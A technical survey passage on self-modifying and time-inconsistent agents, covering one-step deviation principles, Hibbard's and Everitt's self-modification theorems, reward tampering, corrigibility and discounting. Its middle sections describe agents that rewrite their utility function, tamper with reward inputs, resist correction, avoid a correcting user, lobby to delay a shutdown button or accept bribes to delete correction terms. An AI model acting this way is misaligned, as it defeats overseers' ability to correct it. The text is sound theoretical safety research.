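In another undiscounted problem, the agent receives a total of 1 if it pushes at every step forever, and 0 otherwise. If the agent's policy is never to push, then pushing once, or even a million times, before returning to that policy still earns 0. "Never push" therefore passes the self-consistency test at every history, although pushing forever would earn 1. "Always push" also passes, so this problem has self-consistent policies with different values.

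The two failures are mirror images:

| | Button | Pushing forever |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible total | 1 | 1 |
| Policy that fails, earning 0 | Always wait | Never push |
| Are its actions best when scored with V*? | Yes | No |
| Are its actions best when scored with its own true value? | No | Yes |

An agent that never presses the button has a true value of 0, so pressing is clearly better. It goes wrong only if it scores waiting by what it *could* still earn instead of what it *will* earn. "Never push", by contrast, estimates its own future with perfect accuracy. The problem is that the better policy differs from it at infinitely many steps, while the test checks only one step at a time.

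*Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (Streufert, 2023) includes both cases as one-player games. Ann can stop at any step and receive 1, but gets 0 if she never stops, which is the button case. Bob loses 1 if he ever stops and gets 0 if he never does, which is the pushing game with 1 subtracted from every total. A third player, Eda, receives 1 for stopping at some steps, −1 for stopping at the steps in between, and 0 for never stopping. If Eda never stops, any constant between −1 and 1 satisfies the value recursion for her policy, so we can learn almost nothing from the recursion about what she will get.

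### Conditions that rule out the failures

The usual remedy is to require **continuity at infinity**, which means that for every ε > 0 there is a number of steps n such that any two futures that agree for the first n steps have totals within ε of each other. Discounting guarantees this, since the totals then differ by at most γⁿ/(1−γ). Both undiscounted examples violate it. Waiting a million steps and then pressing the button gives a total 1 higher than waiting forever, and pushing forever gives a total 1 higher than pushing a million times and then stopping.

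Capucci, Ghani and colleagues prove the one-step deviation principle from continuity alone in *Infinite Horizon Extensive Form Games, Coalgebraically* (2022). Their argument, restated for a single agent, is as follows. Suppose some policy σ beats π by δ. By continuity, there is an n such that what happens after step n changes the total by less than δ. A policy that copies σ for n steps and then returns to π therefore still beats π, and it departs from π at only finitely many places. Among all policies that beat π with finitely many departures, take one with the fewest. Undoing its last departure gives a policy with fewer departures, which therefore does not beat π. The last departure must then improve the total by itself, with π acting afterwards, so π fails the one-step test at that point.

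Continuity can hold without discounting, as it does for any task that ends after a fixed number of steps. Capucci and colleagues also show that it holds for a bidding game in which endless bidding costs both players an unlimited amount, provided payoffs are measured on a scale that compresses large losses.

Streufert splits the condition into two parts, one for each failure. **Upper-convergence** requires that, as the agent follows any endless future, the amount by which it could still do better than that future shrinks to zero. The button violates this because an agent that waits forever could always still get 1. **Lower-convergence** requires the same of the amount by which the agent could still do worse. The pushing game violates this because an agent that pushes forever could always still ruin everything by stopping. Streufert proves that, under lower-convergence, a policy is optimal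 if it passes the one-step test with its own true value. Upper-convergence matters when the value might be wrong. If both conditions hold, any value function that satisfies the recursion for a policy and stays within the range of totals the agent could get is that policy's true value.

A different approach, from Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage's book *How to Gamble If You Must*, puts conditions on the policy instead of the problem. *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (Sudderth, 1972) recast their result in standard probability theory and extended it to strategies that are optimal up to some ε. At each step, the utility the agent has collected so far plus V* at the current history is the best total still within reach. On average, this sum never rises, since V* already assumes the best possible play, and it falls whenever the agent takes an action that is not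 best under V*.

A policy is **thrifty** if the average of this sum never falls, so that the agent never gives up any value it could have had. It is **equalizing** if, in the long run, the average approaches what the policy earns. Karatzas and Sudderth note in *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2010) that, for a very wide class of problems, the optimal policies are exactly those with both properties. Always waiting at the button is thrifty, since 1 stays within reach, but it is not equalizing, since the agent never collects the 1. "Never push" is equalizing but not thrifty, because the best total within reach drops from 1 to 0 at the first step and stays at 0, which is what the policy earns. With discounting and bounded utility, the part of the sum that the agent has yet to collect shrinks like γⁿ, so every policy is equalizing and only thriftiness needs to be checked.

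This diagnosis is precise, but the agent cannot use it to escape the pushing game, because checking for thriftiness requires V*. An agent that knows only the value of its own policy cannot tell that it has lost anything.

Picking a particular solution of the Bellman equation, such as the smallest, does not always help either. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) studies problems such as flying an aircraft to its destination without a collision. It proves that the highest achievable probability of success is the smallest non-negative solution, assuming that every policy considered eventually reaches either the target or the failure region. The smallest solution is also correct for the button, although waiting forever violates that assumption. In the pushing game, however, the smallest solution is 0 and the correct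 value is 1.

### A one-step principle without discounting?

Abramsky and Winschel, in *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting*, prove a one-deviation principle that requires strategies to be **strongly convergent** instead of assuming continuity. This means that following the strategy from any point in the game, even one that play would never reach, leads to an end after finitely many moves. Under this condition, a strategy profile is what they call a subgame perfect equilibrium if and only if no player gains by changing exactly one choice.

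Capucci and colleagues object that this is not the usual principle. Game theorists usually call a profile subgame perfect if no player can gain from *any* change of strategy, starting from any point. Abramsky and Winschel define the term by comparing the two choices at each point while holding the rest of the profile fixed, which is already a one-step test. Their theorem shows that two ways of stating this test agree. Proving that a profile that passes it is subgame perfect in the usual sense still requires continuity.

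The objection seems right. Strong convergence excludes the agent that always waits at the button, since that agent never reaches an end, but it does not exclude Bob's policy of stopping immediately, which reaches an end from every point and passes every one-step comparison. In Abramsky and Winschel's framework, only finite plays have payoffs, so Bob's better option of never stopping has none. Among policies that eventually stop, Bob's is as good as any other. The argument from finitely many departures proves this without continuity, since the one-step test can miss only an improvement that takes infinitely many changes.

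## When the agent chooses itself as its successor

Hibbard's agent picks the highest-scoring pair of an action and a successor after every history, and it breaks ties in favour of pairs in which it is its own successor. Hibbard needed this definition to settle a doubt about the utility functions he proposed in the same paper. They give an agent no reason to tamper with its own observations, but the agent might still rewrite its utility function into one that does. His Proposition 4 rules this out by showing that, under a few assumptions, π*(h) = (a, π*) for some action a after every history h, so the agent always chooses itself as its successor.

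### The proof and its assumptions

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history h, π* picks an action a′ and a different successor, π′. The tie-breaking rule allows this only if every pair that names π* scores lower, so in particular

Q(π′, h, a′) > Q(π*, h, a′)

Both sides begin with the same action, so the possible percepts, their probabilities and the utility of this step are the same, and the difference must come from later steps. So π′ must do better than π* after at least one percept e. Call the resulting history h′. After h′ each policy picks a new pair, and the pair that π′ picks must score higher than the pair that π* picks. But π* picks a top-scoring pair after every history, including h′, so no pair can score higher than the one it picks.

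The first inequality relies on the rule that the agent changes policy only for a strict gain. Hibbard defends the rule by arguing that self-modification takes effort, which would be wasted if nothing improved. Without the rule, π* could be Delegator, which hands over to Keeper. The inequality also requires π* to be one of the candidates, since otherwise there is no pair (a′, π*) to compare.

The next step, that the same action leads to the same percepts, holds only if the environment can neither read nor change the agent's code. It fails, for example, if a customer pays double to any machine named Buyer. The last step needs a constant discount factor, so that π* maximises the same scores after h′ as it used when looking ahead to h′ from h. An agent whose discounting changes over time might choose a pair after h′ that is best by its standards at that point but poor by its standards at h.

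Having π* among the candidates is a stronger assumption than it looks. By Proposition 4, π* is non-modifying. Every non-modifying solution of Hibbard's equation is self-consistent, and with discounting, a policy that is self-consistent after every history is optimal. So whenever the equation has a solution, Π contains a policy that no policy inside or outside Π can beat. The proposition will usually not apply to an arbitrary set of candidates, such as ten programs that a technician happened to install.

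Hibbard argues that the agent can still improve its beliefs under Proposition 4, because it learns a better model of the world by looking back at its history, and the framework already includes this kind of learning. The agent cannot judge a better model by looking forward, because it would have to use its existing model to do so. It rejects changes to its utility function or discount factor, which it can judge by looking forward.

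### Three ways to score a change

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent submits moves and receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether its move was legal and who has won. Its utility function returns this reward. The designer expects the agent to look for good chess moves, but a bug in the interface also lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

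Here an action is a pair (a, u′) of a world action and the next utility function, and the next policy, π′, is optimal for u′. The hedonistic, ignorant and realistic value functions score such a pair as follows:

Hedonistic: Q(π, h, (a, u′)) = E[ u′(hae) + γ · V(π, h(a, u′)e) ]

Ignorant: Q(π, h, (a, u′)) = E[ u(hae) + γ · V(π, h(a, u′)e) ]

Realistic: Q(h, (a, u′)) = E[ u(hae) + γ · V(π′, h(a, u′)e) ]

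Only the hedonistic function replaces u with u′, and only the realistic one has π′ taking the later actions.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and honest play earns an average of 0.5 a step. An agent whose utility is always 1 has no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose it plays carelessly and earns 0.1 a step on the original scale. Every action includes a choice of utility function, so the agent can switch to the constant utility without missing a move.

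| Value function | Keep the utility function | Set it to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The 1.4 is 0.5 for the present move plus 0.9 times the 1 that careless play is worth from then on.

The hedonistic agent makes the change, and Theorem 14 of Everitt and colleagues shows that this does not depend on the particular numbers. The hedonistic value of any policy is a discounted sum of utilities no larger than 1, so it cannot exceed 1/(1−γ). A policy that selects the constant function at every step reaches this bound whatever moves it makes, and is therefore optimal. The same holds if the successor takes the later actions. After the change, the agent can lose utility only if somebody changes the function back. In the worst case, the agent becomes what the paper calls a survival agent, which cares only about staying in operation and could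 be hard to stop. It might equally not care whether anyone shuts it down, and the paper does not determine which conditions lead to which outcome.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to which successor it names. Theorem 15 concerns changing the successor that a policy names at one point while keeping its world action the same. If the policy and the available successors respond only to world histories, this change does not affect the policy's ignorant value. The percepts have the same probabilities, utility does not depend on the successor's name, and the value is calculated as if the present policy acts at every later step. Naming a disastrous successor therefore does not lower the score. If Buyer names Idler as it buys the new tool, the ignorant value is still 18, because it is calculated as if Buyer will use the tool. In fact Idler takes over and the machine earns nothing.

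Self-modification is harmless exactly when the agent judges the future by its current utility function and also anticipates how its successor will act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) includes only the first requirement in its summary of these results, which is not enough because the ignorant agent meets it too.

### Every optimal policy, however it breaks ties

Theorem 16 concerns the realistic agent. Let its first policy, π₁, have a name and be optimal for the realistic value function, and let πₜ be the policy in force at time t after any number of changes. Then for every sequence of percepts, at the history h that results,

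Q(h, πₜ(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h))

where the original utility function does the scoring. In other words, the policy in force always takes an action as good as the one π₁ would have taken.

To prove this, suppose that πₜ takes an optimal action and names a successor that would act suboptimally after some percept e. Replacing that successor with π₁, while keeping the same world action, doesn't change the value of the present step, because neither the belief nor the utility function depends on names. The future is then strictly better after e and at least as good after every other percept. Since the model gives every percept a positive probability, the average value over percepts rises, which contradicts the assumption that πₜ's action was optimal. The successor must therefore act optimally after every percept, and the same argument applies to the policy it names next.

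Theorem 16 improves on Proposition 4 because it drops the tie-breaking rule. Hibbard's result shows that *some* optimal policy never modifies itself, whereas Theorem 16 covers *all* of them. Everitt and colleagues argue that a result about all optimal policies matters more for safety, since a designer wants to know that things cannot go wrong. They also point out that Hibbard's statement is true of ignorant agents. In the chess case, keeping the utility function and setting it to 1 both score 5 for the ignorant agent, so with Hibbard's rule it would leave the function alone. The rule would hide the flaw in the agent's value function until somebody changed how the agent broke ties.

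The realistic agent may still modify itself. It can switch to a faster program that behaves the same way, or even adopt the constant utility function if the policy that comes with it happens to play chess as well as before. But it cannot hand over to a successor that will act worse in a situation the agent's own behaviour leads to.

The successor of an optimal agent can behave arbitrarily badly, but only after actions that the agent does not take. Delegator is optimal even though its successor, Keeper, would never buy the new tool, because Keeper takes over only once the machine has it. If there were any chance that the new tool would break and leave the machine with the old one, Keeper's refusal to buy a replacement would lower its score, and Delegator would no longer be optimal. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the successor's bad behaviour should never affect what the agent does. But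 this assumes that the machine carries out the actions its policy selects, and a jammed motor could put it in a history that its policy would never have produced.

The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with its inputs. The chess agent's utility is the reward it receives, so a realistic version would not change its utility function but could still reprogram the chess server to report wins.

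### Is the result a tautology?

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its expected utility under its original utility function when its real successors choose the later actions. The realistic value function defines the same quantity recursively, so they concede that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well. They also prove, in Theorem 16, that every later policy acts optimally, but a critic could reply that this only spells out what it means for the first choice to be optimal.

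The best answer to this objection is that designers can easily give an agent one of the other two value functions by accident. Designers who model an agent as separate from its environment, so that its actions cannot affect the agent itself, will normally give it the ignorant function. Building a system to maximise whatever reward signal it receives at each step comes close to giving it the hedonistic one.

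Even the choice of learning algorithm may decide whether an agent chooses itself as its successor. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) report analyses of two standard algorithms. SARSA estimates the value of an action from what the agent actually does next, while Q-learning assumes that the agent will next take the action it currently rates highest. The analyses suggest that some versions of SARSA naturally take account of how a changed reward function will alter later behaviour, while Q-learning naturally ignores it.

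Theorists can make the same choice by default. In a paper on shutdown buttons, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues found that their agent had no incentive to preserve its own shutdown behaviour. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, attributes this finding partly to their model, which places the reward function outside the simulated universe. Nothing in that universe can damage the function, so the agent has no reason to protect it.

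The charge of tautology is therefore partly fair against Theorem 16 alone, but much weaker against the three theorems together. They show that two natural formulas for "maximise expected utility" fail once the agent can change itself, and they identify the term that causes each failure.

There is a philosophical dispute about whether a rational agent has to use the realistic function at all. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal today and fails to achieve it tomorrow never fails to achieve a goal while it has that goal. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button that preserves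 it. The critic says that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and keeping the goal is necessary to get one.

The realistic function gives the same answer as the critic, because it scores both options by Marian's present goal and only one of them produces a blue wall. Another commenter linked the paper's argument to Theorem 14. One of the paper's authors replied that the argument is not about hedonistic agents, and that it would not be irrational for agents to change their goals, though the argument does not predict that they will.

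I find the critic's case more convincing when some risk of failure is involved.

Suppose Marian has a one in ten chance of running out of paint if she keeps the goal. If she counted only failures to achieve goals she still had at the time, abandoning the goal would be the safer option, and by the same reasoning she should abandon every goal she might not achieve.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards choices that preserve its desires, even if those desires are selected at random. This result doesn't require a particular value function, but it is much weaker than Theorem 16, which covers every optimal policy.

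### Correction, learning and exploration

The realistic agent protects its utility function whether or not the function is right. If the designers want to correct a mistake in it, the agent uses its present function to compare a future in which it pursues that function with one in which it pursues the corrected version. Everitt and colleagues say that the agent will resist the correction. *The Veto Variable* extends the point to the people who set and enforce the goal, whom such an agent would treat as part of the environment to influence.

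The reward-tampering paper has a small example. An agent moves around a grid, pushing rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. It gets corrected if the agent walks past a user, and the agent can also alter it by stepping on certain tiles. Everitt and colleagues work out what the optimal agent of each type would do:

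| Type of agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it receives | Alters the function to reward both objects, then collects both |
| Realistic | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Judges by the present function and ignores the effect of changes on its later actions | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence about a fixed but unknown goal | Goes to the user as soon as possible, if it knows that the correction is trustworthy |

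The third agent is essentially the ignorant agent. Its indifference could lead it to damage itself, but also lets the user correct it. The choice between the second and third designs therefore depends on whether accidents or uncorrected mistakes are more dangerous.

The fourth agent avoids the conflict because its utility function never changes. Its uncertainty about what the user wants is part of its beliefs, and as Hibbard observed, an agent has no reason to resist learning. The weak point is the assumed link between the user's feedback and the true goal. The agent never observes the true goal, so it cannot learn this link from data and the designer has to specify it. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. It might also seek information in unwanted ways, such as interrogating the user.

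A similar problem arises when designers give an agent a rough utility function and plan to refine it as the agent learns. Judged by the rough function, each refinement makes later behaviour worse, so a realistic agent will want to become one that no longer learns in this way. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a related danger for machine learners that edit their own learning procedures, where changes that improve performance now can leave the system unable to generalise from later feedback.

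Exploration can disappear for the same reason. Designers often make an agent take random actions at a fixed rate, in case its model of the world is wrong. Suppose the workshop machine has the new tool and spends one step in ten on random actions that earn nothing. Its expected total is then 18, or 1.8 a step, compared with 20 for a successor that never experiments. The machine calculates both totals with its own model, so it gives no weight to errors that the model does not allow for, and it chooses the successor that never experiments.

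*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) looks for goals under which an agent accepts updates to its goal but has no reason to cause them. It tests whether a goal gives the agent such a reason by capping the value of a future with a changed goal at the value of the same future with the goal preserved. If the cap changes which actions are best, the original goal gave the agent an incentive to tamper with it.

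### Agents that give up their reward function

Holtman instead writes the acceptance of correction into the reward function and relies on the agent to preserve it. His simulated agent runs a car factory. At each step it can build ten cars, and it receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric one. After six steps, people press a button to stop petrol production, and from then on the reward for each petrol car is −2. The agent can instead build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. It has an exact model of its world and searches every possible future, with γ at 0.9. It is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense.

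Without a correction, the agent lobbies to delay the press whenever it can. Holtman therefore adds a term that compensates the agent when the press comes. The term equals the value the agent would have expected without the press, minus the value it expects after the press. This makes the agent indifferent to the timing of the press, and in his simulations it stops lobbying, even when one act of lobbying could move the press by five steps.

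The corrected agent mostly treats its reward function as Theorem 16 predicts. At the third step, Holtman offers it an action that builds the usual petrol cars but also changes the reward for an electric car before the press. If the new reward is 0.5 or 1.5, the agent is indifferent, because its successor will still prefer petrol cars, which earn 2. If the new reward is 2 or more, it refuses the action. It refuses at exactly 2 because the successor might then build either kind of car, and the simulator scores a tied successor by the worst of its best actions.

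A character called the Bribal Cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the correction term. The agent turns down four cars but accepts six, and its successor then lobbies to delay the button press. In some runs the agent prepares for the offer in advance. For example, when one act of lobbying moves the press by one and a half steps, the agent first lobbies for an *earlier* press and then takes the bribe. This puts its successor in a position where the successor's behaviour scores best by the original reward function.

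None of this contradicts Theorem 16, because the theorem assumes modification-independence and the bribe makes the outcome depend on the modification itself. The proof replaces a bad successor with π₁ and keeps everything else about the action the same, but here the agent loses the extra cars if it keeps its reward function. The assumption could also fail in less contrived cases. The reward-tampering paper mentions an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate, and one that changes it because the user's reaction would reveal useful information.

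Holtman also tries a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function. The agent then refuses 5,004 cars in exchange for a change but accepts 5,006. The penalty raises the number of cars it requires by exactly 5,000, which are worth 10,000 to it. A larger penalty would raise that number further, but it would also lead the agent to devote many resources to protection against unlikely hazards such as giant meteorites, and make it easier to blackmail. Even with a penalty of 10,000, if someone threatens to alter the agent's reward function unless it hands over two cars, which are worth 4, the agent should comply if it thinks the threat has a one in 2,000 chance of being real, since the expected penalty is 5.

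The agent cannot prevent some changes to itself. Holtman's other intruder, the Unstoppable Weasel, gets into the agent's computer and chews through the wiring, which scrambles the reward function whatever the agent does. Theorem 16 limits only the successors that an agent will choose, so it offers no protection against successors that the environment imposes.

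## Agents whose preferences change over time

Hibbard's proof that his agent chooses itself compares scores that the agent computes at different times, and the proof works only if the agent uses the same standard each time. Many ways of discounting violate this condition because the weight the agent gives to one future date relative to another shifts as the dates come closer, even though its utility function stays the same and it learns nothing unexpected.

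### The 6-or-10 choice

Suppose an agent will have to choose at time 2 between a utility of 6 right away and a utility of 10 at time 3. It counts present utility in full and multiplies all later utility by β = 0.5, however long the delay. At time 1, both rewards are in the future, so the 6 is worth 3 and the 10 is worth 5, and the agent prefers to wait. At time 2, the 6 is immediate and worth its full value, while the 10 is still worth 5, so the agent takes the 6.

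This pattern of weights is called **present bias**. It leads to **dynamic inconsistency**, where the best plan at one time is no longer best later, even though everything has gone as expected.

If the agent can choose its successor at time 1, it will not choose itself, because its own policy would take the 6, which scores 3, while a policy that waits scores 5. Hibbard allows any discount function with a finite total, but his proof covers only a constant discount factor.

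The agent's ideal successor has no present bias. At time 1 the agent multiplies utility at every later date by 0.5, so it wants a successor that weights all those dates equally. Such a successor has no reason to replace itself.

### Which discount schemes keep an agent consistent

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced the problem to the difference between calendar dates and distances in time. Someone may value champagne on 26 September more because it is their birthday, or less because it is months away. Only the second weight, which depends on distance, changes as the day approaches. Strotz showed that weights based on distance leave plans intact only if they fall by the same proportion for each unit of time, as in geometric discounting. The importance of 1958 relative to 1957 is then the same whether judged in 1956 or in 1957.

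Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, extend the result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent at time k gives to utility at time t. They prove that the agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for every t ≥ k

In other words, the weights at any later time must be a rescaled copy of the original ones. Rescaling multiplies the value of every plan by the same number, so it cannot change their order. Conversely, suppose the ratio of a later date's weight to an earlier date's weight changes. If r lies between the old and new ratios, an agent choosing between r at the earlier date and 1 at the later one will prefer one option at first and the other later. In the 6-or-10 example, time 3 counts as much as time 2 when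 the agent is at time 1, but only half as much when it is at time 2. Any r between 0.5 and 1 therefore produces a reversal, and 6 against 10 corresponds to r = 0.6.

| Discount scheme | Weight at time k on utility at time t | Does the agent keep to its plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ^(t−k) | Yes |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 until a fixed date, then 0 | Yes |
| Power | 1/t^b, with b above 1 | Yes |
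| Sliding horizon | 1 for a fixed number of steps from now, then 0 | No |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t−k)), with κ above 0 | No |
| Present bias | 1 now, β · γ^(t−k) later | No |

Power discounting lets an agent look further ahead as it ages without changing its plans. Hyperbolic discounting is a common explanation for why people reverse their preferences. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of people who prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks.

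The theorem also describes the successor that an inconsistent agent would want. At time 1, the agent's ideal successor keeps using d(1, t) for every later date, and this scheme meets the condition. So an agent that can freely choose its successor needs to change its discounting only once, whatever scheme it starts with.

### Naive, committed and sophisticated agents

A third option could give the agent a utility of 4 at time 1 and end the decision problem. The agent's choice would then depend on whether it can bind its successor and whether it foresees its own behaviour.

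| Agent | What it does | Value at time 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | Binds itself to wait for the 10 | 5 |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that it would take the 6, so takes the 4 | 4 |
| Naive | Turns down the 4, expecting to wait for the 10, then takes the 6 | 3 |

The naive agent is Strotz's "spendthrift". The committed one resembles Odysseus, whose order to his crew to tie him up is the paper's epigraph. Strotz's everyday examples of commitment include Christmas savings clubs and his own choice to have a nine-month salary paid over twelve months. He thought that uncertainty about their tastes and opportunities keeps people from committing themselves more often, because it makes keeping options open valuable. An agent that cannot commit can still look for what he called "the best plan among those that he will actually follow", as the sophisticated agent does.

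*The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) shows how to infer an agent's expectations from its choices between sets of options. Without the 4, a sophisticated agent at time 1 would give up as much as 2 units of utility to have the 6 removed, because removing it raises the value of the agent's future from 3 to 5. A naive agent would give up nothing, because it expects to turn the 6 down.

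Naive agents can do much worse than this. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can leave a path at any step, earning 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. It values only rewards at the present step and the next. At every step it prefers to leave one step later, so it never leaves and earns nothing. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.9 would leave at the third step. The naive agent resembles the one that always waits at the button, but its mistake comes from falsely predicting what its successor will do, not from a lack of discounting.

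Mild inconsistency does little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a naive agent's loss, judged by its preferences at time 1, is at most the sum of the changes in its weights from each step to the next. For example, a planner with γ = 0.9 might look only 50 steps ahead to save computation. Its horizon slides forward, which makes it inconsistent, but it loses less than 0.06 out of a possible total of almost 10.

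Foresight sometimes makes no difference to how an agent behaves. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that naive and sophisticated consumers save the same amount if their utility is the logarithm of consumption. Suppose such a consumer has β = 0.5 and 12 units to spread over three dates. The naive consumer plans to consume 6, 3 and 3, but at the second date it changes the remaining 3 and 3 to 4 and 2. The sophisticated consumer foresees this change and still consumes 6 at the first date. An observer could mistake either for a consistent consumer that gives the three dates weights of 3, 2 and 1. Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give general conditions under which the two kinds of agent behave alike and seem to have unchanging tastes.

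### An equilibrium between selves

Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". Later work modelled this as a game with one player for each time step. Each player, or **self**, chooses only the action at its own step and judges the future by its own weights. A policy is a **subgame perfect equilibrium** of this game if, after every history, the current self cannot gain by changing its action while all other selves follow the policy.

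For a present-biased agent that also discounts geometrically by γ, the condition is

π(h) ∈ argmax over a of E[ u(hae) + βγ · V(π, hae) ]

V(π, h) = E[ u(hae) + γ · V(π, hae) ], where a = π(h)

The policy appears on both sides of this definition, as it does in the definition of a self-consistent policy, and the two definitions are the same when β = 1. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* uses the β = 1 version for an agent with a fixed lifetime and calls such a policy optimal and time consistent.

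If β is below 1, the current self multiplies the value of the next history by βγ when it chooses, but V multiplies it by γ, because the agent discounts geometrically between any two future dates. The chosen action therefore need not maximise the right-hand side of the second equation. This means V(π) need not be a fixed point of the Bellman operator, so the earlier proof that all self-consistent policies have the same value no longer works.

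With the Bellman operator, better prospects later also never lowered the value now, but here they can. If the reward at time 2 is 4 instead of 6, the agent at time 2 waits for the 10, which it values at 5, and its future is worth 5 at time 1. Raising the 4 to 6 makes the agent take the reward at time 2, which lowers the value at time 1 to 3. As the reward at time 2 passes 5, the value at time 1 suddenly drops from 5 to 2.5.

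Lattimore and Hutter prove that equilibrium behaviour is sometimes not optimal under any single set of weights. In a variation on the earlier example, the sophisticated agent can have 4 at time 1, 6 at time 2 or 10 at time 3, and it takes the 4. If the rewards are instead 4.5, 4 and 10, it turns down the 4.5 and ends up with the 10. No fixed set of positive weights can make 4 at time 1 worth more than 10 at time 3 and also make 4.5 at time 1 worth less.

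In the discounted case, if no single change of action could improve a policy, the agent would also choose that policy as its successor. When preferences change, a policy can have the first property without the second. In the 6-or-10 choice, the only equilibrium is to take the 6 at time 2, but at time 1 the agent would prefer to replace that policy with one that waits.

### When an equilibrium exists

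With finitely many time steps and actions, an equilibrium always exists, and **backward induction** finds one. The last self picks its best action, the self before it picks its best action given that choice, and so on back to the start. The definition isn't circular because the last self has no later self to predict.

Lattimore and Hutter extend this to an endless future, assuming finitely many actions and observations and that what happens far enough ahead makes almost no difference. For each n, they remove all rewards after step n and use backward induction to find an equilibrium, πₙ. Since there are finitely many actions, infinitely many of these policies agree on what to do at the first step. Infinitely many of those also agree at the second step, and so on, which defines a limiting policy. If some self could gain by departing from the limiting policy, it could also gain by departing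 from πₙ for some large n, which is impossible because πₙ is an equilibrium. Unlike the contraction argument for geometric discounting, this proof does not show that the solution is unique.

An equilibrium can be harder to find when the agent chooses from a continuous range. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari showed in 1973 that Strotz's best plan may not exist, and Gul and Pesendorfer give a version of their example with β = 0.5 and no other discounting:

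- At time 1, the agent picks a number x from 0.4 to 0.8 and consumes 1 − x.
- At time 2, it either consumes 1 and leaves itself a further choice, or consumes 0.4 and is then certain to consume 1 at both time 3 and time 4.
- The further choice, at time 3, is between consuming x immediately and consuming 1 at time 4.

At time 3, the agent takes x if x is above 0.5 and waits if x is below 0.5. The self at time 2 wants the self at time 3 to wait, so it consumes 1 if x is below 0.5 and takes the safe option if x is above 0.5. The self at time 1 prefers that the self at time 2 take the safe option, because its own value is then 2.2 − x rather than 2 − x. It therefore wants x to be as small as possible while still above 0.5.

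The outcome then depends on what the self at time 3 does when x is exactly 0.5, which leaves it indifferent between taking x and waiting. If it takes x, the self at time 1 can choose 0.5 and get 1.7. If it waits, the self at time 1 can get as close to 1.7 as it likes but never reach it, so it has no best choice. The usual definition of a consistent plan breaks ties in favour of the preceding self, which here means waiting, so no consistent plan exists. With geometric discounting, ties were harmless because all selves agreed that the tied options were equally good. Here the self at time 1 wants the self at time 3 to take x, while the self at time 2 wants it to wait.

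The failure therefore depends on both the continuous choice and the tie-breaking rule. Goldman (1980) proved in *Consistent Plans* that an equilibrium exists when the horizon is finite. The example is consistent with this result because an equilibrium lets each self choose any of its best options when several tie. If the self at time 3 takes x when x is 0.5, the example has an equilibrium. But Gul and Pesendorfer point out that no tie-breaking rule based only on past consumption works for every problem.

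Peleg and Yaari's own solution lets behaviour depend also on which options the agent faced in the past. *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty* (Bernheim and Ray, 1986) studies plans that depend on the past only through its effect on the current state, such as the agent's wealth. Such plans do not always exist, but a little smooth randomness in production ensures that they do if the horizon is finite. In the example above, this kind of randomness would smooth the sudden switch at x = 0.5. Gul and Pesendorfer instead replace the separate selves with a single agent that loses utility by resisting temptation. This removes the jumps in value, and on any finite set of problems the agent's initial choices can match those of a Strotz planner.

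### A continuum of solutions

With an infinite horizon, there can be far too many equilibria. In *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, Krusell and Smith (2002) study a consumer who lives forever and decides in each period how much to consume and save. "Quasi-geometric" refers to the combination of β and γ above. They find a continuum of equilibria even when they consider only savings rules that depend solely on current wealth.

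Under these rules, the consumer saves the same amount over each range of wealth, and these amounts rise in steps towards a target. If the consumer saved slightly more than the rule says, its next self would consume all of the extra, and the return is too low for the present self to want that. If it saved slightly less, its next self would drop to a lower step. The next self is indifferent to this drop, but the present self is more patient about the trade-off between the next two periods, so it strictly prefers to prevent the drop. Since neither change is worthwhile, the present self follows the rule too.

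The target can be any level of wealth at which the gross return on the last unit saved is between 1 + (1−γ)/(βγ) and 1/(βγ). For γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, these limits are about 1.22 and 2.22. At β = 1, both are about 1.11, so the range shrinks to a point. Many different staircases lead to each target.

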